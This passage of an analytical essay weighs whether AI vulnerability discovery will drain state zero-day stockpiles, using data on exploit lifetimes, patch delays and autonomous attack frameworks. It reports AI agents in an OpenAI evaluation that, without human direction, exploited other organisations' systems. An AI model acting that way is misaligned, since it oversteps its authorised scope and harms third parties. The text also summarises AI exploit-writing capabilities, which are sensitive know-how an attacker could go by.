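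In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using the model for offensive operations. Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the agency to adapt the model to particular tasks and guide its use. According to TechSpot's summary of the story, *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, one person close to the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. The story did not establish whether the engineers helped with live operations or the agency had used the model in one. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment.

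Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A US official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood an exercise in which authorised testers attacked the agency's own networks to find weaknesses. The exercise is therefore poor evidence of what Mythos could do for attackers who knew nothing about the foreign network they were targeting.

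The agency's access turned out to be unreliable. Later in June the Trump administration imposed export controls on Mythos 5, a newer version for vetted users, and on Fable 5, its more restricted public counterpart. Some NSA analysts were told they would lose Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. One of the article's two anonymous sources thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. About 100 organisations regained Mythos 5 some days later, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). The administration removed the remaining restrictions at the end of the month, about three weeks after imposing them, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

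Three weeks is a short interruption, but an agency with no exploits in reserve might have had to postpone an operation. A finished exploit keeps working after its owner loses access to the model that helped make it, so states that rent their models from a company still have a reason to stockpile some. States that run a model on their own computers have less reason to worry about losing access, which is one attraction of open-weight models.

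### What criminals and other states have done

In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that the group believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminals had found a flaw in a popular open-source system administration tool that let them bypass two-factor authentication if they had a valid password. The group had high confidence that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The code contained long, textbook-style explanations and a severity score that the model had apparently made up.

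The criminals planned to attack many victims at once, but Google reported the flaw to the tool's vendor first and may have prevented the attack. The criminals probably found this zero-day with AI and lost it before they could use it. The flaw was a mistaken assumption in the program's logic, which fuzzers tend to miss and language models are increasingly good at spotting. Programs that fuzzers have tested for years may contain many more flaws like it, and attackers and defenders can now both search for them.

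State-backed groups have used AI for more routine work. APT45, which Google links to North Korea, sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Google's analysts thought the resulting arsenal would be impractical to manage without AI. These exploits target n-days, but zero-day exploits need repeated testing too. An agency that could give that work to a model would have more people free to look for flaws.

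Attackers gave AI more independence during 2026. In the second quarter, an attacker who had broken into one organisation's cloud systems used AI agents to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials from other victims in under six hours. Google had still not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), published in September.

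By November, Google had found a system called exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed. The system connected several language models to write exploits from newly published fixes for popular web applications, and it launched them without human help. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that the server also held stolen data and that the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. That month the FBI warned that attackers had been using another framework, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, energy and other sectors. Google also found signs that a group linked to China was building its own framework, probably for espionage.

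These frameworks mostly restock n-days, which are little use against the careful targets that states save their zero-days for. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* reports Google's explanation that models are especially effective on flaws vendors have already fixed, because the attacker can concentrate on limited material, such as the old and new versions of the code. Looking for a zero-day requires a much broader analysis.

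Google's analysts also found that the frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. A state that used one to deliver a valuable zero-day could lose the exploit on first use. Google expects the frameworks to become harder to detect as the models improve.

An accident in July 2026 is better evidence that AI can supply zero-days. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating turned to other organisations' systems without any human direction and, over days to weeks, found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in them. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and was one of the victims, confirmed what had happened, as did the AI evaluator METR. An intelligence agency that deliberately used a similar model to find zero-days could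 presumably do at least as well, although its targets would often be better defended and it would want to avoid detection.

Access to good models still limits some attackers. Google named the cost of premium models and computing power as one of the main barriers to criminal use. Some criminals avoid this cost by breaking into companies' cloud accounts and using or reselling the companies' access to AI. In several cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, the fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day. Cost is a much smaller obstacle for an intelligence service.

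Finding vulnerabilities takes less skill than it did. Lbath and colleagues examined who received credit in public vulnerability records. The share of credits going to people and organisations with no previous credit fell every year from 2022 to 2025, when it was 51%, then rose to 70% in the first ten months of 2026. These newcomers reported what they found, but attackers can use many of the same tools, so the number of people who can find flaws for an attack has probably grown as well.

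### How long defenders keep a lead

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it expected other companies to catch up within 6 to 12 months. Buchanan thought the computing power behind Mythos Preview would delay others, especially countries subject to US export controls on chips, but he wouldn't guess for how long.

GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, came out in August, four months after Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview. Anthropic compared the two on a set of vulnerabilities in browser engines, the part of a browser that displays web pages. According to Lbath and colleagues, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, a difference too small to tell the models apart. The test covered only exploit writing for one kind of software, so GLM-5.3 may still be worse at finding flaws. But Mythos Preview's clearest advance over earlier models was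 in exploit writing, and its lead over open-weight models in that skill lasted four months.

Other comparisons give longer delays. Lbath and colleagues collected estimates from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the UK's AI Security Institute and Epoch AI, and added their own, based on benchmark scores and documented work on real software.

| What the estimate compares | How far open-weight models trail |
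|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 with the leading US models (US Center for AI Standards and Innovation) | About 4 months |
| Open with closed models (UK AI Security Institute and Epoch AI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Scores on twelve security benchmarks | About 8 months (range 5.4 to 10.0) |
| First documented discovery of real flaws without human help, with most findings correct | About 10 months |
| First documented discovery of real flaws without human help, with findings as accurate as an expert's | About 14 months |

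The two longest delays are upper limits, because they depend on when somebody published a result. A model may have been able to do the work months earlier, and attackers have no reason to publish. The shorter estimates are a better guide to when an attacker could first have had the capability.

Even on those estimates, an attacker with an open-weight model is always some months behind. In August such an attacker had roughly the exploit-writing ability that Anthropic's partners had in April, and by then the partners had newer models. The delay protects a product only if its vendor uses the time. Under a 90-day disclosure deadline, four months is long enough to find a flaw, report it and publish a fix, with about a month left for users to install it. Four months would be too short for a power company that updates its control systems once a year.

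The delay also offers no protection from states that already have the leading models. The NSA was using Mythos Preview at about the same time as the first Glasswing partners. China's government may have unannounced models. Buchanan expected that if Chinese companies had built such a model, China would have used it for espionage, and doubted that China would have given it to defenders first.

### New code brings new flaws

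Mozilla's claim that software defects are finite applies to a program that has stopped changing. Most programs keep growing, and AI now writes much of the new code. At the error rates that Ablon and Bogart cite, a million new lines would contain 3,000 to 20,000 mistakes, and 30 to 2,000 of them would survive a thorough review. Only a small share would be useful to an attacker, but every release adds more of them.

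Those rates are for code that people wrote. AI may make fewer mistakes per line but still add more flaws in total because it can write much more code. Repairs can add flaws too. On one benchmark that Lbath and colleagues cite, a language model working alone introduced new vulnerabilities while patching old ones. Maintainers have had better experiences with systems that test their patches and leave the final check to a person.

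Long before language models were used to find vulnerabilities, researchers disagreed about whether searching ever uses up a program's flaws. One older study found no clear decline in the flaws found in mature software, while another found that OpenBSD's flaws became scarcer after years of audits. Lbath and colleagues see no sign so far in the 2026 records that old code is running out of flaws. If that continues, attackers won't have to depend on new code for new exploits.

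Pre-release scanning and memory-safe languages should make new code safer. Memory errors fell from 76% of vulnerabilities in Google's Android platform in 2019 to under 20% in 2025. Buchanan also hopes AI will help programmers prove mathematically that a program has no flaws of a given kind, though in April he said the field was nowhere near doing this for ordinary software. The two guests could imagine a future in which new code is secure and vendors have fixed most old flaws. They called this a hope rather than a prediction, partly because some companies no longer exist to fix what they sold.

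Newly introduced flaws also help attackers only against targets that run new software. A spy who wants to read someone's phone gets new code to search with every update, but a saboteur targeting a factory that runs ten-year-old software gains nothing from a mistake a programmer made last week. The saboteur may not need new exploits, though, if an old one still works there.

### Are defenders still ahead?

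Defenders began searching for flaws with the best models before most attackers could, and they have searched on a much larger scale. Public records suggest this has helped them. Lbath and colleagues found that vulnerability records from vendors and projects about their own software rose 2.8 times in 2026, while those from outsiders, such as independent researchers and bug-bounty programmes, rose 1.6 times. From 2022 until then, outsiders' records had grown faster. The researchers conclude that the owners of code have gained the most from AI so far. The comparison excludes flaws that their finders kept secret, so it can't show how many new exploits intelligence agencies acquired over the same months.

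Restricting the strongest models has given defenders some time, but probably only months. Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of whether access controls reduce misuse, and they advise defenders to assume that attackers already have these abilities. The restrictions slow criminal gangs more than they slow governments that can negotiate their own access.

Attacks have changed less than the tools. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat group, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers mostly still go after known, unfixed flaws, "just with much greater speed and scale". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged the attacks of autumn 2026 faster and cheaper but not novel. Lbath and colleagues found incidents in which attackers had used AI agents, but no source that attributed a measurable share of intrusions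 to such agents.

This is good evidence that criminals have not needed a large new supply of zero-days, but much weaker evidence about states. If a state had used AI to double its stockpile this year and left the new exploits unused, neither Google nor the British agency would have had an attack to examine.

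## The view that fixes arrive too late to matter

A third view is that finding flaws sooner with AI makes little difference to stockpiles, because fixes take so long to reach the target. Once someone else has found the flaw behind an exploit, the exploit's remaining life depends on how quickly people check the report, write and release a fix, and install it.

### The cost of turning reports into fixes

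In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) argue that the capacity to fix flaws is now scarcer than the ability to find them. "Bugonomics" is their name for the economics of finding, proving and repairing software flaws. They divide the cost of a search into five parts: producing possible findings, checking them, showing what an attacker could do with them, preparing fixes and tests, and having maintainers review and release the result. Language models have made the first part cheap, so the number of flaws that are fixed depends increasingly on the other four.

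In their model, the cost of one accepted fix is the cost of producing, checking, repairing and reviewing all the findings, divided by the number of real vulnerabilities among them. A tool that doubles the number of reports without finding more real vulnerabilities makes each fix more expensive, because somebody has to read the extra reports.

Claude Opus 4.6 reported 112 real bugs in Firefox, but Mozilla accepted only 22 as vulnerabilities, so reviewers had to read about five reports for each one accepted. Pesoli and colleagues assume that checking a report takes an expert between half an hour and two hours, at $100 to $250 an hour. That comes to between $255 and $2,545 for each accepted vulnerability. They also assume that running the model costs $227 to $909 per accepted vulnerability. Making discovery free would therefore save only about a quarter of the total if both costs are at the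 top of their ranges, and about half if both are at the bottom. Neither total includes writing, reviewing or releasing a fix.

AI has since taken over some of the checking. The maintainers of curl confirmed only about 5% of the reports they received in 2025, but by October 2026 their lead was describing many good ones. Even good reports take time to handle, because a maintainer has to work out which versions have the flaw, judge whether the proposed fix will break something else, and coordinate a release with everyone who builds on the project. Many open-source maintainers do this work in their evenings and at weekends, whereas a company can budget for the hours.

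Although their paper supports this view, Pesoli and colleagues think money and better tools could reduce the delay in fixing vulnerabilities. They think defenders can gain the advantage if the companies that depend on open-source software pay for the checking and send maintainers tested fixes. They want people to judge AI tools by the number of accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time.

### How long vendors take to release a fix

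AI can already write many fixes. By October 2025 Google's CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. OpenAI has since reported that only 0.53% of the fixes from Defense Factory, its repair service for selected partners, had to be withdrawn.

Lbath and colleagues nevertheless found no clear change in how long vendors take to release fixes. They sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors and gives them 120 days to fix each flaw. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days. It rose to 148 days in the most recent quarter, but that figure covers only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws.

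The deadline probably explains some of this stability. A vendor with 120 days has little reason to rush out a fix for a flaw that nobody seems to be exploiting, even if AI wrote the fix on the first day. The sample is also limited to flaws that vendors fixed, so reports still awaiting a fix do not affect the median, and none of its advisories credits an AI system with the discovery.

Chrome's public bug tracker includes bugs found by AI. Google's developers took a median of 50 days to fix bugs reported by outsiders from 2020 to 2023, and 36 to 45 days in 2026. For reports that named an AI system as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days. Those reports may have described more serious flaws or come with better demonstrations, so AI did not necessarily speed up the repair. But a well-staffed vendor can work much faster than the 120-day deadline requires.

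At a small project, a known flaw can go unfixed for years. PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. In October 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found critical flaws in it. PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). When PHP runs out of memory, it jumps to its clean-up code, which may then act on half-finished data. An attacker who controls that data can take over the server. The maintainers didn't think the problem was serious at first, and they debated how to fix it without breaking other people's extensions. An AI system could have shown them earlier that an attack was possible, but they would still have had to decide which extensions to risk breaking.

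Even a released fix may leave part of the vulnerability in place. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes, about 7% of which did not fully remove the vulnerability.

### Which reports get fixed at all

Many vulnerability reports never lead to a fix. Lbath and colleagues compared several programmes that report flaws to software projects and found that the share of flaws fixed varied with how the reports reached the people responsible for the code.

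| Programme | How reports arrive | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service (within 90 days) | Through the project's own workflow | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Project Zero, Google's research team (2019–2021) | Curated | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep | Curated | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, an AI system | Curated | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, an automatic tester for Linux (within 90 days) | In bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
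| Patch the Planet, run by the security firm Trail of Bits | In bulk | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | In bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| XBOW, an AI agent on a bug-bounty platform | In bulk | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

Outside maintainers fixed 5 to 26% of the flaws reported in bulk and 58 to 94% of those in curated reports. Sending fewer, better reports may get more flaws fixed, but the table does not prove it, because the programmes searched different software, reported flaws of different severity and allowed different amounts of time for fixes. Anthropic's totals include everything it had sent by early November 2026, while Project Zero counted after most of its reports had been open for months or years.

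Maintainers usually deal with the most dangerous flaws first, and those are the ones that states keep, so the low figures don't mean that a stockpiled exploit has a 75 to 95% chance of surviving a bulk report. The syzbot figure predates language models, so the backlog is an old problem, but AI has greatly increased the number of reports added to it.

Vendors that scan their own code avoid much of this queue, and three of them have shipped fixes at many times their earlier rate. Exploits for those vendors' products are more likely to stop working than exploits for a small open-source library that the same products may contain.

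### How long targets take to install a fix

Vendors often hold a finished fix until a scheduled release. Microsoft issues most of its security updates on the second Tuesday of each month, though it releases urgent ones sooner. Mozilla has moved its smaller Firefox updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. AI can help test a release, but vendors also have to consider how often customers will tolerate updates.

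Customers then take weeks to install a fix. For its annual report on data breaches, the telecommunications company Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations handled flaws in a catalogue kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which lists a flaw once there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it. Organisations have most reason to fix these flaws, yet in 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*.

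The security company Qualys supplied the repair records behind those figures. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of the recorded cases were still open and 9% had no near-term prospect of repair. The median time from detecting a case to closing it stayed at nine days, a different measure from Verizon's 43 days for fixing a flaw completely. Organisations closed more cases than ever before but fell behind because the number of cases had grown nearly eightfold in four years, to 527 million. Qualys, which sells software for automating this work, concludes that people cannot keep up without it. The records end before Mythos Preview and the surge in new vulnerabilities in 2026.

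Adding Verizon's 43 days to the 96 to 119 days that vendors take gives roughly five months from report to full installation. The sum is crude because it combines medians from different sets of flaws, but it shows why fixing speed matters more as discovery gets faster. RAND's exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years, so five months made little difference. If AI finds the flaw six months after the exploit is ready, another five months nearly doubles the exploit's life.

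The PHP flaws, which researchers nicknamed PHP2Shell, show that patching can stall even during an emergency. PHP released fixes on 21 October 2026, and server operators updated about 4.3 million services on each of the next two days. By the following Monday, they were updating about 346,000 a day. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that after nearly a week, only about a quarter of the services that revealed their version were running a fixed one, and 32.5 million were not. About two weeks after the release, some 29 million of 46 million servers were still vulnerable.

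Those counts, from the internet-scanning company Censys, probably overstate the problem. Some Linux distributions install a fix without changing the version number, so their users look unprotected when they are not. About 60 million other services don't show their version.

Attackers also can't break into every unpatched server. According to SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, PHP2Shell depends on how the server is built and configured, and there was no widespread successful exploitation by the afternoon of 26 October. A skilled team may do better than the first attackers. Trail of Bits said it had an unreleased exploit that worked reliably on ordinary production servers.

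### Equipment that seldom or never gets a fix

These averages don't describe some systems. Factories and power stations may install updates only during scheduled maintenance, because stopping the equipment is expensive or dangerous. Medical devices often run software that only the manufacturer can change. The security company Forescout warns that such devices are often unmanaged and unpatched, so their owners may not know which ones have a newly published flaw.

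Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* explains that, among unsupported products, attackers particularly like old routers and firewalls, which sit between an organisation's network and the internet. In February 2026 CISA ordered US civilian agencies to remove these devices within 12 to 18 months, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace End-of-Support Edge Devices Within 18 Months* (2026). An exploit for one of them could work throughout that period even if everyone knew about the flaw.

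Ordinary software can end up in the same position when an organisation has too few people to maintain it. According to IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell*, about 24 million of the 43 million PHP services that revealed their version ran 8.1 or older, for which PHP offered no finished update. The developers published source code changes for three old versions, but someone had to build and install them. Only 8.8 million of the vulnerable services could have moved to a ready-made fixed version.

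Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, said in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* that PHP also provides the control pages for many network appliances and embedded devices. He expected unmaintained systems to remain "targets for a long time".

AI can write a fix for an abandoned product if someone has the source code, but the equipment's owner may have no approved way to install it. Replacing the equipment costs money and sometimes requires a shutdown. A state planning sabotage may therefore be able to use an exploit for such equipment for years after AI finds the flaw.

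### A published fix shows others where the flaw is

Attackers can learn about a flaw from its published fix. They compare the program before and after the update, find the part that changed, and work out what mistake the change corrects. If the new version checks the length of a message, for example, the old one probably fails when a message is too long. Attackers then try to turn that failure into an exploit for systems without the update.

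Turning a fix into a working exploit used to take experts days or weeks, which gave users time to install the fix. WannaCry appeared 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used. In a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 published flaws.

In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, tested whether the AI model Mythos Preview could build exploits from 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs programs on web pages. It built working exploits for eight of them, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla had typically published these fixes in its source code 19 days before the release that delivered them to users, so an attacker could have had an exploit before most people were able to update.

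Windows was a harder test because Microsoft does not publish the source code. Mythos Preview produced eight exploits from 21 fixes to the core of the system. The exploits gave an ordinary user full control of the machine and cost an average of about $2,000 each. Mythos Preview would have finished all eight before Microsoft's automatic update service, on its standard schedule, delivered the update to any device.

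Neither test covered a complete attack. The Firefox exploits ran against the engine alone, without the sandbox that protects a real browser, and the Windows exploits work only for someone who already has access to the machine. An attacker would also need to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. However, the ability to write exploits is no longer limited to one restricted model. Lbath and colleagues cite a demonstration in which the open-weight GLM-5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each came out. Whether attackers have become faster in practice is still disputed.

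News of a flaw sometimes spreads before the fix is released. The identifiers of the PHP flaws began circulating on forums about a day before the release, and a security firm accidentally published a video of its working exploit. One software supplier made fixed versions available more than six hours early. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* records scanning by tools named after the flaws more than nine hours before the official release, although some of that traffic came from defenders. Amazon saw attempts to exploit the flaws four days before the release, and it remains unclear how those attackers learned of them.

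After publication, a stockpiled exploit may therefore still work, but others can now copy it. This makes it less valuable for espionage, because another intruder may alert the target, and security teams now know what signs to look for. The target can also protect itself without the fix. Governments in several countries took websites offline as a precaution when the PHP flaws became public, and a utility that cannot update a controller may be able to disconnect it. These measures weaken the claim that slow installation keeps stockpiles intact, since they can make an exploit useless even on an unpatched system. They help least where the equipment has to stay connected.

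### Targets that patch quickly

The best reply to this view is that average patching times don't represent the organizations that states target with zero-days. Those ministries, armed forces and technology companies have good security teams and update quickly.

Some installation figures support this. Within a week of the PHP release, nearly three-quarters of the services on the newest version had the fix, compared with about a quarter of all services. Microsoft's update service normally offers an update to 90% of an organisation's devices within seven days and forces a restart on the eleventh day. The best-run organisations in Qualys's data start fixing dangerous flaws before CISA lists them.

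Governments are also setting shorter deadlines. In June 2026 CISA gave US civilian agencies three days to deal with the most dangerous flaws, down from an average of two to three weeks. Agencies can meet the deadline by disabling the affected equipment or taking it off the internet (Satter 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*). They have until early December to comply with the directive, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could keep to three days.

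The reply is largely right for phones, browsers and cloud services. Once the vendor releases a fix, an exploit for these products may work for only days against a careful target. But even the most careful target has to wait for a fix, which still takes about a hundred days for many products.

Careful organisations also own equipment they update less carefully than their laptops. @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026) reports that attackers used PHP2Shell and a Linux flaw to break into 25 firewalls and management servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Three of them appeared to belong to US government environments. The attackers stole passwords and private keys, which might let them back in even after someone installed the fix.

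Slow fixing will continue for flaws outside CISA's new three-day deadline, which applies only to those that meet at least three of four conditions: the system is on the internet, attackers are known to have used the flaw, they can automate the attack, and it gives them control of the system. In Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026), a CISA official says that only 1% of the flaws at one agency met that test, while more than 60% could wait for the next system update. If an industrial controller is not on the internet and attackers are not known to have used a flaw in it, that flaw can meet at most two of the conditions. The deadline would not apply, although a saboteur might hold such a flaw in reserve.

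## The arithmetic of expiry and replacement

The three views differ on how fast exploits expire, how fast their owners replace them, and how long a fix takes to reach the target. A small model shows how much each factor matters.

Suppose a state has S working exploits and adds r new ones a year. Each exploit expires at a rate h, so the state loses hS of them a year, and the stockpile changes at the rate

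dS/dt = r − hS

A small stockpile grows, because additions exceed losses, and a large one shrinks. Either way it settles at r/h, where the two are equal.

The 6.9-year mean life in the RAND study gives an expiry rate of h = 1/6.9, or about 0.145 a year. At that rate, a state that adds ten exploits a year would end up with about 69. If exploits expired five times as fast, the stockpile would gradually shrink to 14, with about 40 left after one year and 27 after two. The state would have to add 50 a year to get back to 69. The fivefold increase is only an illustration, since nobody has measured one.

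People who expect stockpiles to empty think h will rise much more than r, while those who expect attackers to restock think r will keep up. Others point to slow fixes and doubt that h will rise as much as the speed of discovery does, at least for exploits aimed at poorly maintained systems.

*Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, by another RAND team (Tierney, Wilson and colleagues), describes a more detailed simulation of this kind. The team assumed that the Marines would buy 20 exploits, implants and other components a year and wanted at least five working at all times. Twenty a year was enough if each lasted about as long as past flaws had, or as long as the gap between major software updates. If each lasted only until the next minor update, the Marines would have to buy 40 a year. The estimated five-year cost was $125 million to $375 million under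 the longer lifetimes, and about $625 million for the most complex weapons under the shortest.

In the simulation, new weapons arrived in yearly batches, so the number in working order rose and fell. The simple formula, r/h, gives only the average, which could hide months with too few working weapons.

### How long an exploit or a chain survives

If an exploit expires at a constant rate of h per year, it survives T years with probability e^(−hT). A chain of n flaws works only while all of them do, so if they expire independently at that rate, the chain survives with probability e^(−nhT). Spares raise the chance of still having a working exploit, because the owner needs only one of them to survive.

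| Still working after one year | h = 0.145 | Five times that rate |
|---|---|---|
| One exploit | 87% | 48% |
| A chain of four flaws | 56% | 5.5% |
| At least one of three interchangeable exploits | 99.8% | 86% |

Faster expiry harms chains far more than single exploits. Three spares would almost make up for it, providing 86% compared with the 87% that one exploit used to provide.

Both calculations are correct only if the flaws expire independently. Flaws in a chain may sit in the same product, where one scan can find several of them, or may rely on the same kind of memory error, which one new protection can block. If all four flaws always expired together, the chain's chance of surviving the year at the faster rate would be 48%, not 5.5%. Spares would also be less useful, because three exploits that always expired together would be no safer than one, and the 86% would fall to 48%. An owner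 therefore gains more from spares in unrelated products than from several in the same browser.

The chain formula also treats h as the rate for a single flaw, but Ablon and Bogart counted an exploit as dead when outsiders found any one of its flaws, and some exploits used more than one. The single-flaw rate should therefore be a little below 0.145. The seven exploits that RAND grouped as "mixed or other", most of which combined different types of flaw, had an expected life of only 3.9 years. This fits the formula, which predicts shorter lives for exploits that combine flaws, but the support is weak because the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 9.4 years.

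### Does a constant rate fit RAND's data?

If exploits expired at a constant rate, a quarter would be gone after 2.0 years, half after 4.8 and three-quarters after 9.6. RAND's figures were 1.51, 5.07 and 9.53 years. The last two are close, but the first quarter expired sooner than it would at a constant rate. RAND's year-by-year table shows the same pattern.

| Years since discovery | Surviving in RAND's data (95% interval) | Predicted by a constant rate |
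|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% (71–85%) | 87% |
| 2 | 71% (62–78%) | 75% |
| 5 | 50% (40–59%) | 48% |
| 8 | 33% (21–46%) | 31% |

The prediction for the first year is outside the interval. Exploits expired at a rate of about 0.24 in that year and about 0.11 over the next four. A likely reason is that outsiders find the easy flaws early, which leaves the harder ones. If so, a stockpile of old exploits is safer than the average suggests, as long as other people keep searching in the same way. A new kind of search could change which flaws are hard to find.

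The settling point is less sensitive to this problem than the survival formula is, because a steady stockpile equals the number of exploits added each year multiplied by their average life, whatever the pattern of lifetimes. But that average is uncertain, because the 95% interval for h is 0.113 to 0.186 and the sample leaves out the 13 "immortal" exploits. For a target that runs unsupported products, an h of 0.145 is probably too high.

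### Why replacement time matters

An operation usually needs one particular capability, such as a way into a certain make of controller, and the total number of exploits matters less. The capability works for 1/h years on average. Suppose its owner then starts to rebuild it at once and takes L years. The share of the time for which it is available is

1/(1 + hL)

| Replacement time | h = 0.145 | Five times that rate |
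|---|---|---|
| 22 days | 99% | 96% |
| 52 days | 98% | 91% |
| 1 year | 87% | 58% |

If exploits expire five times as fast, an owner who can build a replacement in 22 days is barely affected, but one who needs a year lacks the capability more than 40% of the time.

RAND's 22 days covers only writing the exploit, not finding a flaw or preparing for a particular target. Developers told Ablon and Bogart that finding a flaw took two weeks to three months, and about a month on average. Adding that month gives the 52 days in the table. That total excludes failed searches. One team had been studying a single product for 18 months.

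Availability depends only on the product hL, so an owner can offset a fivefold rise in the expiry rate by rebuilding five times as fast. AI that speeds up only part of the work will not achieve this. Suppose a replacement takes a year, with 52 days spent finding the flaw and writing the exploit and the rest spent preparing and testing it for the target. If AI cut the 52 days to nothing, availability at the faster expiry rate would rise only from 58% to 62%. However, the owner might not have to repeat all of the preparation. If Stuxnet's makers had lost one of their Windows flaws, they would still have had their copy of the plant.

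### What slow fixes do to the expiry rate

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models a flaw's life as the time until defenders discover it, plus its wait in a queue for repair, plus the repair itself. At the baseline rates, discovery takes an average of 4 arbitrary units of time, and waiting and repair together take 5. If defenders double the speed of discovery alone, the average life falls only from 9 units to 7. If they double the speed of repair as well, it falls to 2.8, because faster repair also shortens the queue.

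The paper's main result concerns flaws that attract a growing number of attackers. When AI doubled the speed of both sides, the expected number of attacks per flaw rose from 34 to infinity, because the few flaws that defenders were slow to find drew ever more attackers. A state with a secret exploit tries hard to avoid attracting other attackers, so the result applies better to published flaws than to stockpiles. But for stockpiles too, speeding up one step achieves little if defenders are slow at another.

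*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) estimates that half of vulnerable systems receive a patch within about 100 days. It assumes that a constant fraction of the remaining systems install the patch each day, which gives an average wait of 144 days. RAND's 6.9 years usually ends when the vendor publishes a fix, so it already includes the roughly 100 days vendors take to produce one. Adding the 144 days gives a rough average working life of 7.3 years on an ordinary target. If AI made discovery five times as fast and nothing else changed, that life would fall to about 2.0 years, a factor of 3.6 instead of 5. Even if discovery were instant, an exploit would last about eight months on average while the patch was produced and installed.

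Vendors and users are responsible for those eight months, and only they can shorten them. Lohn and Jackson, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), modelled what would happen if AI wrote both exploits and patches instantly. According to CSET's one-page summary, *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, 30% more systems would be exposed a hundred days after disclosure than under 2022 conditions, because people would still be slow to install the patches.

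### When the supply of undiscovered flaws runs down

So far r has been a fixed number, but attackers can only find flaws that exist and that nobody has fixed. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, treats the undiscovered flaws in a system as a pool, U, that drains and refills:

dU/dt = η − d − χ

Here η is the rate at which programmers introduce new flaws, d is the rate at which searchers discover them, and χ is the rate at which flaws disappear without anyone finding them, for example when programmers rewrite a component. The discovery rate rises with searchers' effort and with the number of flaws left to find.

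If nobody adds flaws, the case that fits Mozilla's claim, continued searching eventually empties the pool. If developers keep adding flaws faster than rewriting removes them, the pool shrinks to a lower level and stays there. No matter how good their tools are, searchers then find flaws only as fast as developers add them. Old software that gains no new flaws still keeps its existing ones if nobody searches it.

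Faster search therefore produces a temporary surge of discoveries. The think tank IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this a possible "discovery boom", in which models uncover flaws that have built up over years. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues similarly that Mythos Preview had many easy flaws to find and that AI discovery will favour defenders in the long run. When more flaws have built up, a smaller speed-up in discovery is enough to overwhelm the people who fix them.

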